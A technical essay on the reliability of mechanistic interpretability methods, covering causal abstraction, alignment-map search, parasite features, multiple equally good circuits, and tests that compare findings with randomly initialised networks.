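The diagonal patch scored perfectly even though it changed only one direction. A search with more freedom can get a perfect score for an algorithm that the network does not use, or for an untrained network. To see why, we need to define more exactly what it means for a network and an algorithm to match.

### Two routes to one answer

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) treats both the network and the algorithm as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule for computing it from earlier ones. Running a model $M$ gives every variable a value, and $\mathrm{Run}(M)$ stands for all of these values together. An intervention $i$ replaces the rules of some variables with fixed values, and $M_i$ is the resulting model.

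Two maps connect a network $N$ to an algorithm $A$. The state map $\tau$ translates the network's internal values into values of the algorithm's variables. The intervention map $\omega$ translates an intervention on the network into one on the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if

$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Run}(N_i)\big) = \mathrm{Run}\big(A_{\omega(i)}\big)$$

for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ covers. On the left, we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention and then run the algorithm. If both routes always lead to the same values, the maps commute.

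The task with two pairs of shapes gives a small example. Let the inputs $x_1,\dots,x_4$ be 0 or 1. The algorithm sets $B_1$ to 1 if $x_1 = x_2$, sets $B_2$ to 1 if $x_3 = x_4$, and answers 1 if $B_1 = B_2$. A network adapted from Geiger and colleagues has four hidden ReLU units:

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\quad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1),\quad h_3=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_3-x_4),\quad h_4=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_4-x_3).$$

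If the first pair matches, $h_1$ and $h_2$ are both 0; otherwise one of them is 1. The state map therefore sets $B_1$ to 1 when $h_1 = h_2$, and likewise sets $B_2$ to 1 when $h_3 = h_4$. Later layers output 1 if $h_1+h_2$ equals $h_3+h_4$.

On the input 1, 1, 1, 0, the hidden values are 0, 0, 1, 0. These correspond to $B_1 = 1$ and $B_2 = 0$, and the algorithm and the network both output 0. Suppose we then overwrite $h_1$ and $h_2$ with 1 and 0, their values on an input that begins 1, 0. The intervention map translates this to setting $B_1$ to 0. Both of the algorithm's variables are then 0, so it outputs 1. In the network, both sums are 1, so it also outputs 1.

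In this example, each variable of the algorithm has its own group of units, which makes the abstraction *constructive*. Trained networks usually spread a variable over many units, so researchers first describe the hidden state in new coordinates, using an invertible alignment map $\phi$, and look for the groups there. To swap a variable, they convert the hidden states of two inputs, exchange some coordinates and convert back. With $h_b$ for the hidden state of the base input, $h_s$ for the source input and $k$ for the number of swapped coordinates, the new state is

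$$h^{*} = \phi^{-1}\big(\text{first } k \text{ coordinates of } \phi(h_s),\ \text{the rest of } \phi(h_b)\big).$$

The choice of $\phi$ matters even in a tiny circuit. Geiger and colleagues describe one with two internal units, $D_1$ and $D_2$. $D_1$ is 1 if the first pair matches, and $D_2$ is the final answer, computed directly from all four inputs. The output copies $D_2$, and nothing uses $D_1$. No unit records whether the second pair matches. But if $\phi$ keeps $D_1$ as the first coordinate and sets the second to 1 when $D_1 = D_2$ and 0 otherwise, the second coordinate always equals $B_2$.

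On the input 1, 1, 1, 0, the units are $D_1 = 1$ and $D_2 = 0$, so the coordinates are 1 and 0. Changing the first coordinate to 0 and converting back with $\phi^{-1}$ gives $D_2 = 1$, as the algorithm predicts. The same happens for every swap, so the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 1. But $\phi^{-1}$ performed the algorithm's last step, comparing the two pairs, and the circuit only copied the result to its output.

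### Training the map

Distributed alignment search (DAS) usually limits $\phi$ to a rotation of the hidden state. The search for a single direction is the case $k = 1$. The general procedure is:

1. Choose a variable of the algorithm, a layer of the network and a number of coordinates $k$.
2. Draw a base input and a source input. Run the algorithm on the base input with the variable's value from the source, and record its answer.
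3. Make the corresponding swap in the network.
4. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent so that the network gives the recorded answer a higher probability. Leave the network's own weights unchanged.
5. Repeat with many pairs, then measure IIA on new ones.

Only the $k$ swapped directions affect the result, so *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), which looks for arithmetic variables in Llama, trains only those.

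Researchers often treat a high score as enough to accept the algorithm. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) says that "high IIA means the causal hypothesis is faithfully implemented." This inference would be reasonable if maps for false hypotheses usually failed, and rotations often do fail. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) trained rotations to find the carry digit in two versions of a language model. On held-out problems, the swap produced the predicted answer 1.6% of the time in one version and 12.5% in the other. Scores were about as low on the problems used for tuning, so the search had not found a good rotation even for those. However, the definition of causal abstraction does not require the map to be a rotation.

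### Any algorithm, any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if $\phi$ can be any invertible function. They proved that any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network that solves the task, for interventions that swap in values from other inputs. The theorem has five assumptions:

1. The inputs are countable, meaning that one could put them in a list, even an endless one. This is true of text and digital images.
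2. Two different inputs never produce the same hidden state in any layer. Sutter and colleagues prove that this holds with probability 1 for randomly initialised transformers, if we ignore rounding.
3. In every layer, each possible answer has at least one hidden state that makes the network give it without a tie.
4. The algorithm fits into the network. Each of its variables can have its own unit, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in every layer.
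5. The network solves the task.

The second assumption rules out the ReLU network above. The input pairs $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$ both give $h_1 = h_2 = 0$, so the hidden layer loses the value of $x_1$. No map could align that layer with an algorithm that stores $x_1$ there.

To see how the proof works, take a different network with four binary inputs. It has memorised the right answer for all 16 input combinations, and its two hidden units have a different pair of values for each combination. Although the network only looks up answers, we can show that it "computes" $B_1$ by building the map as follows.

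1. Give each of the 16 hidden states new coordinates $(u,v)$, so that no two inputs have the same $u$ or the same $v$. Either coordinate then identifies the input. Let $u$ stand for $B_1$ and $v$ be the spare.
2. Without a swap, $\phi^{-1}$ simply undoes $\phi$. The network runs as usual and gives the right answer, by the fifth assumption.
3. A swap combines the source's $u$ with the base's $v$. There are $16\times15 = 240$ such combinations of two different inputs. None of them is one of the original 16 points, so we are still free to decide where $\phi^{-1}$ sends them.
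4. Each combination identifies both inputs, so we can work out what the algorithm would answer. Pick an unused hidden state for which the network gives that answer, and let $\phi^{-1}$ send the combination there. The third assumption guarantees one such state. Networks are continuous, so there are infinitely many others around it.

Every swap now produces the algorithm's answer, so IIA is exactly 1. For deeper networks, Sutter and colleagues repeat the construction layer by layer and use the spare units to carry information forward.

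The same construction works for a rival algorithm that stores $x_1$ instead of $B_1$ and makes both comparisons at the end. The two algorithms predict different answers for 128 of the 240 swaps, so we only need to send those 128 combinations to different hidden states. The map is a lookup table of the algorithm's predictions, and the network has to be able to output them.

### Perfect scores for untrained networks

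The theorem shows that a suitable map exists but doesn't show that training can find it. Sutter and colleagues tested whether it can, using reversible neural networks as maps, which are non-linear but easy to invert. For comparison, they used rotations and the studied network's own units without any conversion.

The first network had three layers of 16 units and had learned the two-pair task, with lists of four numbers in place of shapes. With rotations, the scores for $B_1$ and $B_2$ fell sharply in the third layer, which suggests that the variables are easier to find early in the network. With non-linear maps, the scores were nearly perfect in every layer, so they no longer showed where the variables were easier to find. The most complex map also scored over 80% on the same network with random weights.

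They then turned to Pythia, a family of language models with published checkpoints from throughout training, and to the indirect object task. Their algorithm has one variable, which records whether the person giving something was named first or second, and it outputs the other name. With non-linear maps at the middle layer, the results were:

| Pythia models | Can do the task | IIA |
|---|---|---|
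| Untrained, 31 to 410 million parameters | no | perfect at every size |
| Trained, 31 and 70 million | no | high, but lower than before training |
| Trained, 160 and 410 million | yes | perfect or nearly so |

These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. A network that can't do the task can still pass, because IIA counts only runs with a swap, and in those runs the map determines the hidden state that the later layers receive. An untrained network still gives different prompts different hidden states, and some hidden states lead to "Mary" and others to "John", which is nearly all the map needs.

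Training did not always find a map that worked. In one of five further runs of the largest model, even complex maps failed. In the small network, the algorithm that stores the first object scored about 50% with every kind of map. When Sutter and colleagues trained the non-linear map for this algorithm on only 1,000 examples, it reached over 99% accuracy on them. With 1.28 million examples, it stayed below 55% even on the training data, probably because the map was too small to memorize that many examples.

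A confidence interval would not have revealed a problem with the untrained models. If a trained map agreed with the algorithm on all of 10,000 new swaps, Hoeffding's inequality would give a 95% interval from 0.986 to 1. This interval would be valid for this map and these prompts, but it would not be evidence about whether the network uses the algorithm, because a network with random weights has not learned to identify indirect objects.

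### Allowing only linear maps

The obvious fix is to return to rotations, and Sutter and colleagues' results partly support it. The largest Pythia model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer non-linear map scored almost perfectly at every checkpoint, including the one before training. The scores of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy and were close to perfect only in the fully trained model.

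Better evidence comes from small networks whose algorithm was known. Sutter and colleagues trained them on a logic task that two algorithms can solve. The first computes "P and Q" and "Q and R" separately, then checks whether either is true. The second computes "P or R", then checks whether Q is also true. When they trained a network to use the first algorithm, linear maps gave that algorithm a nearly perfect score and the second about 0.75. When they trained a network to use the second, linear maps gave the first about 0.65. Non-linear maps removed almost all of the difference between the two algorithms' scores in both cases.

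Linear maps could therefore tell the two algorithms apart here, although 0.75 is not a low score for a wrong algorithm. It is harder to justify assuming that a network stores its variables linearly, and some small recurrent networks do not. Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly, but researchers have mostly searched with linear methods. Sutter and colleagues say they are inclined to believe in linear representations after seeing their own results, but cannot justify this formally.

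A follow-up paper, *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, November 2026), shows that requiring the mapping to be linear is not enough to make a perfect score meaningful. A linear map can combine two unrelated directions, one that separates the inputs by some property and one that changes the output, so that the property seems to control the output.

Suppose a model's hidden state contains two numbers. The first, $a$, is −1 for "the man" and 1 for "the woman", and the model doesn't use it to choose a verb. The second, $b$, determines the verb, with a negative value giving "is" and a positive one "are". Both subjects are singular, so $b = -1$ for both. Now use the invertible linear map

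$$\phi(a,b) = (a+b,\ a).$$

The man's coordinates are $(-2,-1)$ and the woman's are $(0,1)$. Copying the woman's first coordinate into the man's state gives $(0,-1)$, which converts back to $a=-1$ and $b=1$. The model now outputs "are". The swap seems to show that a feminine subject causes a plural verb, which is false in English and in this model.

A rotation can't do this in this example. Patching along a direction at an angle $\theta$ to the first axis raises $b$ by $2\cos\theta\sin\theta = \sin 2\theta$, which is at most 1, so $b$ never gets above 0. But if the two subjects were further apart, at $a = -2$ and $a = 2$, patching along the diagonal would raise $b$ by 2 and produce "are". Consistent with this, Sutter and colleagues prove one theorem for invertible linear maps and another, with stricter conditions, for rotations.

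The experiments used a rotation followed by an arbitrary linear map on just two coordinates. This was enough to make gender seem to control whether the verb was singular or plural on held-out prompts in Pythia-1B. Rotations alone had a weaker effect. The direction that changes the verb can be one the model normally uses, unlike the inactive unit in Makelov and colleagues' toy network.

The hypothesis that gender determines the number of a verb is implausible, but the second case tests a plausible one. Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, and a benchmark included the hypothesis that it uses a variable for carrying the one. Searches with rotations had not found such a variable, but a search with the more flexible map found a plane in which swaps changed the answer by 10, as the algorithm predicts. When Sutter and colleagues removed this plane, accuracy was 98.8%, compared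 with 99.1% for the intact model and for models with random planes removed.

Other components may have compensated for the missing plane, so this result alone doesn't rule out that the model uses it. But the same kind of map could use the carry to change the answer by amounts other than 10, which no sensible addition algorithm would do. Together, the two results make it likely that the high score came from the map.

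Restricting maps to rotations is therefore safer than allowing any linear map, but the results can still mislead. A rotation may score well because it combines two unrelated directions, or score poorly because the network stores the variable in a more complicated way.

### Counting the map's complexity

Researchers could give complex maps less credit instead of banning them. If an untrained network needs an eight-layer map and a trained one needs only a single layer, the difference is informative even though both scores are perfect. Something like this happened with Pythia, where maps with one or two layers reached perfect scores only later in training.

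Researchers debated a similar problem with probes, small classifiers trained to predict a property such as a word's grammatical role from a network's hidden states. A powerful probe can learn to work out the property on its own, so its success may be weak evidence of what the network represents. As Sutter and colleagues recount, researchers suggested comparing a probe's accuracy with its ability to memorise arbitrary labels, reporting accuracy for probes of different complexity, or measuring how compactly a probe describes the data. None became the agreed solution.

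Interventions were meant to test whether the network uses the information, not only whether it is present. But while a probe only reads the hidden state, an alignment map also determines, through $\phi^{-1}$, what the rest of the network receives. In the proof, this allows the map to supply the algorithm's answers.

A curve of accuracy against complexity would still be more useful than a single score, especially next to the same curve for an untrained network. But choosing where on the curve a map becomes too complex is difficult. The number of layers measures complexity for one type of map, and two hypotheses might rank differently with another type. Measuring complexity also fails to detect parasite features, since the map in the example with "the man" and "the woman" needs only one addition.

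Limiting how much a map can stretch the hidden state would help with that example. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines a network's representations using linear maps that cannot make any vector longer. Applying this limit to both $\phi$ and $\phi^{-1}$ rules out the map $(a+b, a)$ but still allows rotations. The false result would therefore disappear when the subjects are at −1 and 1, but not at −2 and 2.

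### Testing on new inputs

A lookup table has no entries for new inputs, so another reply is to require that the map generalise to them. Sutter and colleagues used different sentences for training and testing in their main Pythia experiments, but the same names could appear in both. When they used separate sets of names, no map worked on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, the non-linear map still scored perfectly and the linear one scored fairly high.

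On the evidence so far, this is the most successful reply. A simple change to the test distinguished a network that had learned the task from one that had not. It also showed that untrained models' perfect scores depended on which names were used to train the map.

However, the experiment did not test a false algorithm on a trained model, which is the more common danger in practice. In the logic task, non-linear maps gave the wrong algorithm nearly perfect scores, even though the inputs were random numbers and so almost every test input was new. Parasite features also passed on held-out prompts. New examples of the same kind are therefore not enough, and the test has to change something that a genuine mechanism would handle but a map fitted to the training data would not.

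Geiger and colleagues make this kind of prediction central to explanation. If we use the algorithm with $B_1$ and $B_2$ to explain how a child can say whether two pairs of pictures show the same relation, we should expect the child to succeed with arrows in place of faces. Likewise, if a language model has a variable for whether a price lies between two limits, the variable should still work when the price is in Turkish lira. They cite work in which variables found with linear maps helped predict a model's behaviour on such variants. A map can fail these tests, but a researcher has to decide which variants the algorithm should cover. A failure may mean only that the network uses the algorithm for a narrower set of inputs.

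### Which descriptions belong to the network

The theorem revives an old argument in philosophy. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if an object implements a computation whenever some mapping links its physical states to computational ones, then almost anything implements almost any computation. David Chalmers replied that the parts of the object must also have the same causal relations as the parts of the computation. Geiger and colleagues point out that Sutter and colleagues' result threatens this stricter definition too, because an unrestricted mapping can first redefine what the parts are.

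They accept that, in a minimal sense, a network implements every algorithm for which a suitable map exists, because the map lets a researcher fully control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that every such implementation explains the network's behaviour. A good explanation must also predict what the network will do on new inputs or after further training, and they expect this only when the algorithm's variables correspond to states "native to how the system works".

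We might be able to identify those states with a theory of representation. Geiger and colleagues discuss three conditions for an internal state to represent a property: it carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and the state can be wrong. These conditions do not exclude the circuit in which $D_2$ holds the answer and nothing uses $D_1$. If we may redefine the circuit's parts and operations, its states carry the right information and have the right effects. Geiger and colleagues conclude that an account based only on causal roles is not enough, and that we need to know more about how a system learns and generalises. I think this is right, but a researcher with a map and a score of 100% still has no test for whether the map is native.

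*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) considers the case where we already know which block of coordinates stands for each concept. It proves that a change of coordinates keeps each concept in its own block under every possible abstraction only if the change rearranges values within blocks and then moves coordinates to new positions, with each concept following its own coordinates.

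Their example is close to the map for the two-unit circuit. It starts with two binary variables, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and replaces the first with $y_1 = x_1 \oplus x_2$, which is 1 when they differ, while $y_2 = x_2$ stays the same. Setting $x_1$ to 0 now means copying the current value of $y_2$ into $y_1$. The equation with $\tau$ and $\omega$ still holds if we allow this operation, but the operation no longer sets one part to a fixed value. The criterion therefore explains why a map that computes part of the algorithm is suspicious. To apply it, however, a researcher must already have the right blocks, and in a language model researchers use DAS to look for those blocks.

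## When several explanations fit equally well

An alignment map that works like a lookup table can fit almost any algorithm to a network. Even without such a map, a researcher who studies the network's own units, with no change of coordinates, may find several explanations with perfect scores.

### A network with two perfect circuits

A statistical model is a family of probability distributions $P_\theta$, one for each value of an unknown quantity $\theta$. The model is identifiable if different values always give different distributions:

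$$\theta\neq\theta' \implies P_\theta\neq P_{\theta'} .$$

For example, if the data depend only on the sum of two unknown numbers, no amount of data can show whether the numbers are 1 and 4 or 2 and 3.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, extend the definition to explanations. The researcher chooses a distribution $\mu$ of questions about the network (such as what it outputs on a random prompt after a random ablation), a class $\mathcal{E}$ of allowed explanations (such as all circuits) and a measure of error $D$. The risk of an explanation $e$ is its average error,

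$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q\sim\mu}\big[D\big(q(N),\,e(q)\big)\big],$$

where $q(N)$ is the network's actual answer to question $q$ and $e(q)$ is the answer that the explanation predicts. The task is identifiable if only one explanation in $\mathcal{E}$ has the lowest risk, apart from differences that the researcher has agreed to ignore.

A tiny network can fail this condition. Suppose it takes two inputs, A and B, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if they differ (XOR). It has four hidden units, and it adds the values of the first three, subtracts the fourth, and outputs 1 if the total is above 0.5.

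| A, B | $h_1$: A without B | $h_2$: B without A | $h_3$: A or B | $h_4$: A and B | $h_1+h_2$ | $h_3-h_4$ | Network's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The circuit $h_1, h_2$ detects when one input is 1 and the other is 0. The circuit $h_3, h_4$ detects when at least one input is 1, then excludes the case where both are. Either circuit gives the right answer on all four input pairs when the other two units are set to zero, although the circuits share no units and follow different steps.

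Confidence intervals can't help us choose between the two circuits. Both agree with the network on all 2,000 random inputs, so they have the same Hoeffding interval, from 0.970 to 1, and a paired comparison shows no difference on any input.

The task becomes identifiable if $D$ compares totals instead of answers, because each small circuit gives 1 where the network gives 2, and only the full set of four units matches. New inputs can also expose a difference. Suppose the inputs may be fractions, with $h_1 = \max(A-B,0)$ and $h_3 = \min(A+B,1)$. For A = 0.3 and B = 0, the network's total is 0.6, so it answers 1, while each circuit's total is 0.3, so it answers 0. But a researcher who cares only about answers to whole-number inputs has no reason to run either test. *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* (2026) similarly argues that two biological circuits that control movement have the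 same function only relative to an output that the observer chose.

### Counting every explanation

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this kind of count on multi-layer perceptrons they had trained to compute logic gates such as XOR. The networks, with two inputs and two small hidden layers, were small enough to search almost exhaustively, which the researchers did in two directions.

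Starting from the network, they looked for circuits that on their own gave the right answer on every input, then for every consistent way to label a circuit's units as logic gates. Starting from the algorithm, they listed the ways to build the target gate from AND, OR and NOT, then looked for units where swapping values between inputs always had the predicted effect (an interchange intervention accuracy of 1). The table gives results for two networks with three units per hidden layer, and averages over many networks.

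| | First XOR network | Second XOR network | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect circuits | 85 | 59 | 52.3 |
| Interpretations per circuit | 536 | 1,936 | 2,270 |
| Algorithms with a perfect mapping | 2 of 2 tested | 4 of 56 | 2.7 |
| Perfect mappings in total | 159 | 12 | 9.9 |

A circuit can have so many interpretations partly because a unit may take more than two values. A unit that outputs A + B has a value of 0, 1 or 2. It is an OR gate if we count it as "on" above 0.5, and an AND gate if we count it as "on" above 1.5. Other interpretations differ only on combinations that never occur. In the four-unit network, $h_3$ is never 0 while $h_4$ is 1, so the last step of the second circuit could be "$h_3$ and not $h_4$" or "$h_3$ differs from $h_4$". A researcher could settle this by forcing $h_3$ to 0 and $h_4$ to 1. The circuit's total would be −1 and its answer 0, which fits "$h_3$ and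 not $h_4$" but not "$h_3$ differs from $h_4$". However, the experiment would put the circuit in a state it never normally reaches.

Some of the count is also a matter of notation. Two of the four algorithms for the second XOR network are

$$\neg(A\wedge B)\wedge(A\vee B) \quad\text{and}\quad \neg\big((A\wedge B)\vee\neg(A\vee B)\big),$$

which are the same formula rewritten by De Morgan's laws, and they map to the same units. The other two are a similar pair with a redundant check that at least one input is 1. Few people would call these four different mechanisms. The ambiguity about location is harder to dismiss, because two hidden units in this network both computed "A or B" and either could fill that role in the mapping.

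Méloux and colleagues also varied the networks and their training to see what would reduce the number of explanations.

| Change | Circuit interpretations | Algorithm mappings |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers of 5 units instead of 2 | median rises from 38 to 910,000 | median rises from 8 to 3,700 |
| Training on up to four gates at once | fewer | fewer |
| Noise in the training inputs | fewer circuits (29 instead of 52), but more interpretations in total (285,000 instead of 107,000) | no clear change |
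| Training to a much lower error | little change | slightly fewer algorithms |
| More balanced training inputs | fewer | no clear change |

Training on several gates probably helps because the network has less spare capacity for each one, but the effect levelled off after four gates. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Preferring the smallest circuit didn't narrow the candidates to one explanation either, and the researchers ask why one extra node should rule out a completely different candidate.

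These networks are far simpler than language models. In a somewhat larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the researchers found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone. The problem is therefore unlikely to be limited to logic gates, but this count doesn't show how many of the circuits differ in ways that matter.

### Redundancy

The four-unit network also shows how ablation can understate a component's role. Removing $h_1$ and $h_2$ leaves accuracy at 100%, and so does removing $h_3$ and $h_4$. Removing all four makes the network always answer 0, which lowers accuracy to 50%. Testing each pathway separately would therefore suggest that neither contributes to accuracy. Philosophers call this overdetermination, where several causes are present and each would have been enough on its own.

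Researchers have to remove several components together to see their role, as with GPT-2 Small's name movers and their backups. Removing every pair of edges in GPT-2 Small in turn would take about 528 million tests, and removing only two edges at a time may not be enough.

Redundancy also makes the result of an automated search depend on the order in which it removes units. A search that removes one unit at a time from the four-unit network is left with $h_3$ and $h_4$ if it starts with $h_1$, but with $h_1$ and $h_2$ if it starts with $h_3$ and $h_4$. In a large network, small differences in the data can have the same effect as changing the order, which may explain some of the instability of discovered circuits.

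Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, looked for redundancy in three language models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The models answered two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" (Scar). For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and patched in their values from the first step alone, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" This often made the model prefer the first step's answer, "Simba" in this example. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. Among the questions where patching all 12 changed the model's preference, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it on 3 of 10 questions for one model, 7 of 10 for another and 7 of 8 for the third.

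Such pairs were much more common when the model only weakly favored the right answer (13 of 15 cases) than when it strongly favored it (4 of 13), although Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the data. When a model is close to changing its answer, many small disturbances can change it, so two subsets that each do this are not necessarily two copies of a mechanism.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, trained a search to find circuits for the indirect object task in GPT-2 Small and penalised it for reusing edges. Two of the resulting circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges but shared only 96, compared with about 46 expected by chance. With all other edges set to zero, each circuit chose the right name on every prompt. The researchers then found 20 good circuits, and the set of edges common to all of them kept shrinking as they found more. They conclude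 that each circuit is one of many valid realisations, and that this redundancy is part of the model's normal operation.

The evidence for the second conclusion is weaker. When Chen and colleagues removed the first circuit, the rest of the model fell to 46% accuracy, about chance for a choice between two names, even though it still had 93% of the second circuit's edges. If the second circuit were an independent pathway in the intact model, we would expect it to preserve the behaviour, as in the four-unit network. The 96 shared edges may be essential to both circuits, or the search, which optimised performance with everything else set to zero, may have found routes that work in that setting but contribute little in the intact model.

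### Many circuits, one mechanism?

Different circuits could also be variants of a single mechanism that share some components. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this with the 75 circuits from their copying task. Each prompt has five random words, a target word, ten distracting words and then the first five words again, and the model has to produce the target. The circuits come from five Pythia models. The words are drawn from one of four frequency bands or, as a control, from all four in proportion to how common the words are.

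Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, so word frequency affected which edges the search found. To see whether this mattered, the researchers started with the edges found in all five conditions, added the edges found in only one condition, and measured how much accuracy rose on that condition's prompts and on the other conditions' prompts.

| Pythia model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Gain on own prompts, points | Gain on other prompts, points |
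|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.80 | 0.76 | 12.2 | 9.9 |
| 160 million | 0.59 | 0.56 | 30.4 | 28.2 |
| 410 million | 0.45 | 0.43 | 45.0 | 43.4 |
| 1 billion | 0.48 | 0.47 | 51.3 | 48.5 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.39 | 0.37 | 75.6 | 73.3 |

Edges that looked specific to rare or common words helped almost as much with other words. In all but the smallest model, edges found in at least three of the five conditions were enough to recover 99% of the accuracy that the strictly shared core lacked. The shared core also contained most of the heads known to copy sequences. Some of these heads record which word came before each position, and others use that record to find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy the word that followed it.

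A control experiment showed that the method can detect a real difference. The researchers trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table, depending on the first token. In the six models where separate ablations confirmed that the two rules used different components, adding the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. In a smaller test on subject-verb agreement with the same Pythia models, edges specific to one band again helped with the others.

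Two other results are weaker than they look. The researchers swapped internal states between prompts from different bands, and in the four larger models the output followed the swapped state at least 94% of the time. But these figures come from late layers, where the state at the last token may already contain the answer, so they are weak evidence of how the model found it. In the second result, pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 78–93% of prompts. Two circuits that are each right 88% of the time and make unrelated errors would agree in this way on $0.88^2+0.12^2 = 79\%$ of prompts, and at 96% accuracy they would agree on 92%. The circuits' average accuracy was roughly in this range, so unrelated errors would produce about the same agreement.

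Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that structural differences alone don't show that two circuits are different mechanisms, and that one circuit doesn't uniquely identify a mechanism. Their evidence supports two causes of these differences, noise in the search and the existence of several equally good subgraphs, but they say that only ablating multiple circuits could show whether the model itself has independent pathways. The transfer results make a single mechanism the most plausible explanation for this task.

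*Explanation Multiplicity* disputes that reading for GPT-2 Small on the indirect object task. It varied the search method, ablation, score and other settings, and the median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their edges. Circuits agreed about whether the answer was right on 60% of prompts, but this was barely above chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.015 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The most common conclusion placed the behaviour mainly in early layers (41% of circuits), and the second most common placed it in late layers with only a few components (28%).

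This is weak evidence against a shared mechanism, because many of these circuits could hardly do the task. A third of them had ten edges, and circuits of that size were right about half the time. The largest circuits are more informative, since they were right on about 95% of prompts and still made largely unrelated errors. The copying circuits showed a similar pattern. In both studies, circuits with similar average accuracy may fail on different prompts, so they are interchangeable only for some purposes.

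### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Researchers who speak of "the circuit" for a task usually assume that there is only one. The best argument for requiring uniqueness is that incompatible accounts of the same computation can't all be true. The four-unit network does one definite thing, which is to run both pathways and add the results. Two circuits tie only because the score doesn't cover whatever lies outside them. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria that would require an explanation to account for the components it leaves out. People who require uniqueness can still aim to establish all four claims, but until they have excluded the alternatives, they can assert only the effect and sufficiency claims, not the algorithm or uniqueness claims. They may have to wait indefinitely, because different accounts can make identical predictions, as the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian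 formulations of classical mechanics do.

Others accept a class of equivalent explanations. They no longer claim that particular edges and units are the unique explanation, but they still claim to identify the algorithm at a coarser level. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* defines two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. It estimates equivalence by checking whether altered versions of two models can be told apart by their internal representations. On hard-coded transformers that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 once, the method clearly separated programs that sort the list from programs that count duplicates. On the indirect object task, the average score was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two families.

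It is hard to decide how coarse the description should be. The two circuits in the four-unit network are the same if the algorithm is described as "compute XOR" and different if the description includes the intermediate steps. At the coarsest level, any two networks with the same outputs are equivalent, so a claim about their algorithm gives no information about what happens inside them.

A third position is to judge explanations by the predictions and control they allow. In the *Dead Salmons* paper, Méloux and colleagues argue that no single explanation is correct for every purpose. But once a researcher has fixed the questions, the allowed explanations and the measure of error, there is an objective answer to which explanation does best, and it may be unique. Someone who takes this position keeps the effect and sufficiency claims but gives up the algorithm and uniqueness claims as statements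 about what the network really computes. They treat an algorithm as a useful model of the network.

Even so, people who want control can't ignore alternative explanations. Suppose an engineer wants to stop the four-unit network from detecting differences, and removes $h_1$ and $h_2$ because that circuit has a perfect score. The behaviour doesn't change. If the engineer also wants to predict the effect of each possible removal, both small circuits give wrong predictions, and the best explanation is the one that includes both pathways. Someone who requires a true explanation to be unique would choose the same one.

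## Random controls and models with known mechanisms

Several incompatible explanations can share a perfect score, so researchers need to know how often a false explanation scores highly. They can test this on cases where they already know the right answer. For example, they can apply the interpretability method to an untrained network, where any learned mechanism it finds is a false positive. They can also build a network that runs a known algorithm and compare the method's explanation with that algorithm.

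### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found places in its brain where activity predicted the emotional scenes. The researchers had tested each of the many small volumes in the brain scan without correcting for the number of tests.

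Méloux and colleagues named their *Dead Salmons* paper after this experiment and produced a similar result with BERT, an early language model. They replaced all of its weights with random numbers and ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews. Several of the main directions of variation in its activations correlated with whether the review was positive. A probe trained on the activations also predicted this better than chance.

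Multiple testing may explain some of the correlations, but it probably doesn't explain the probe's result. A random network still gives each word its own vector, so the average over a sentence contains information about which words are in it. A probe can learn that "terrible" goes with bad reviews. It would then be using real information, but from the text rather than from anything the network learned.

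### Comparing a finding with random networks

The remedy proposed by Méloux and colleagues is a hypothesis test in which the null hypothesis is that the finding could have come from a random network:

1. Apply the interpretability method to the trained network and record how well the explanation fits, $T_{\text{obs}}$. For a probe this could be its accuracy on new examples, and for a circuit its faithfulness.
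2. Make $B$ copies of the network with the same architecture and random weights.
3. Repeat the same analysis on each copy, including any search or training, to get $T_1,\dots,T_B$.
4. Compute the p-value

$$\hat p = \frac{1+\#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}.$$

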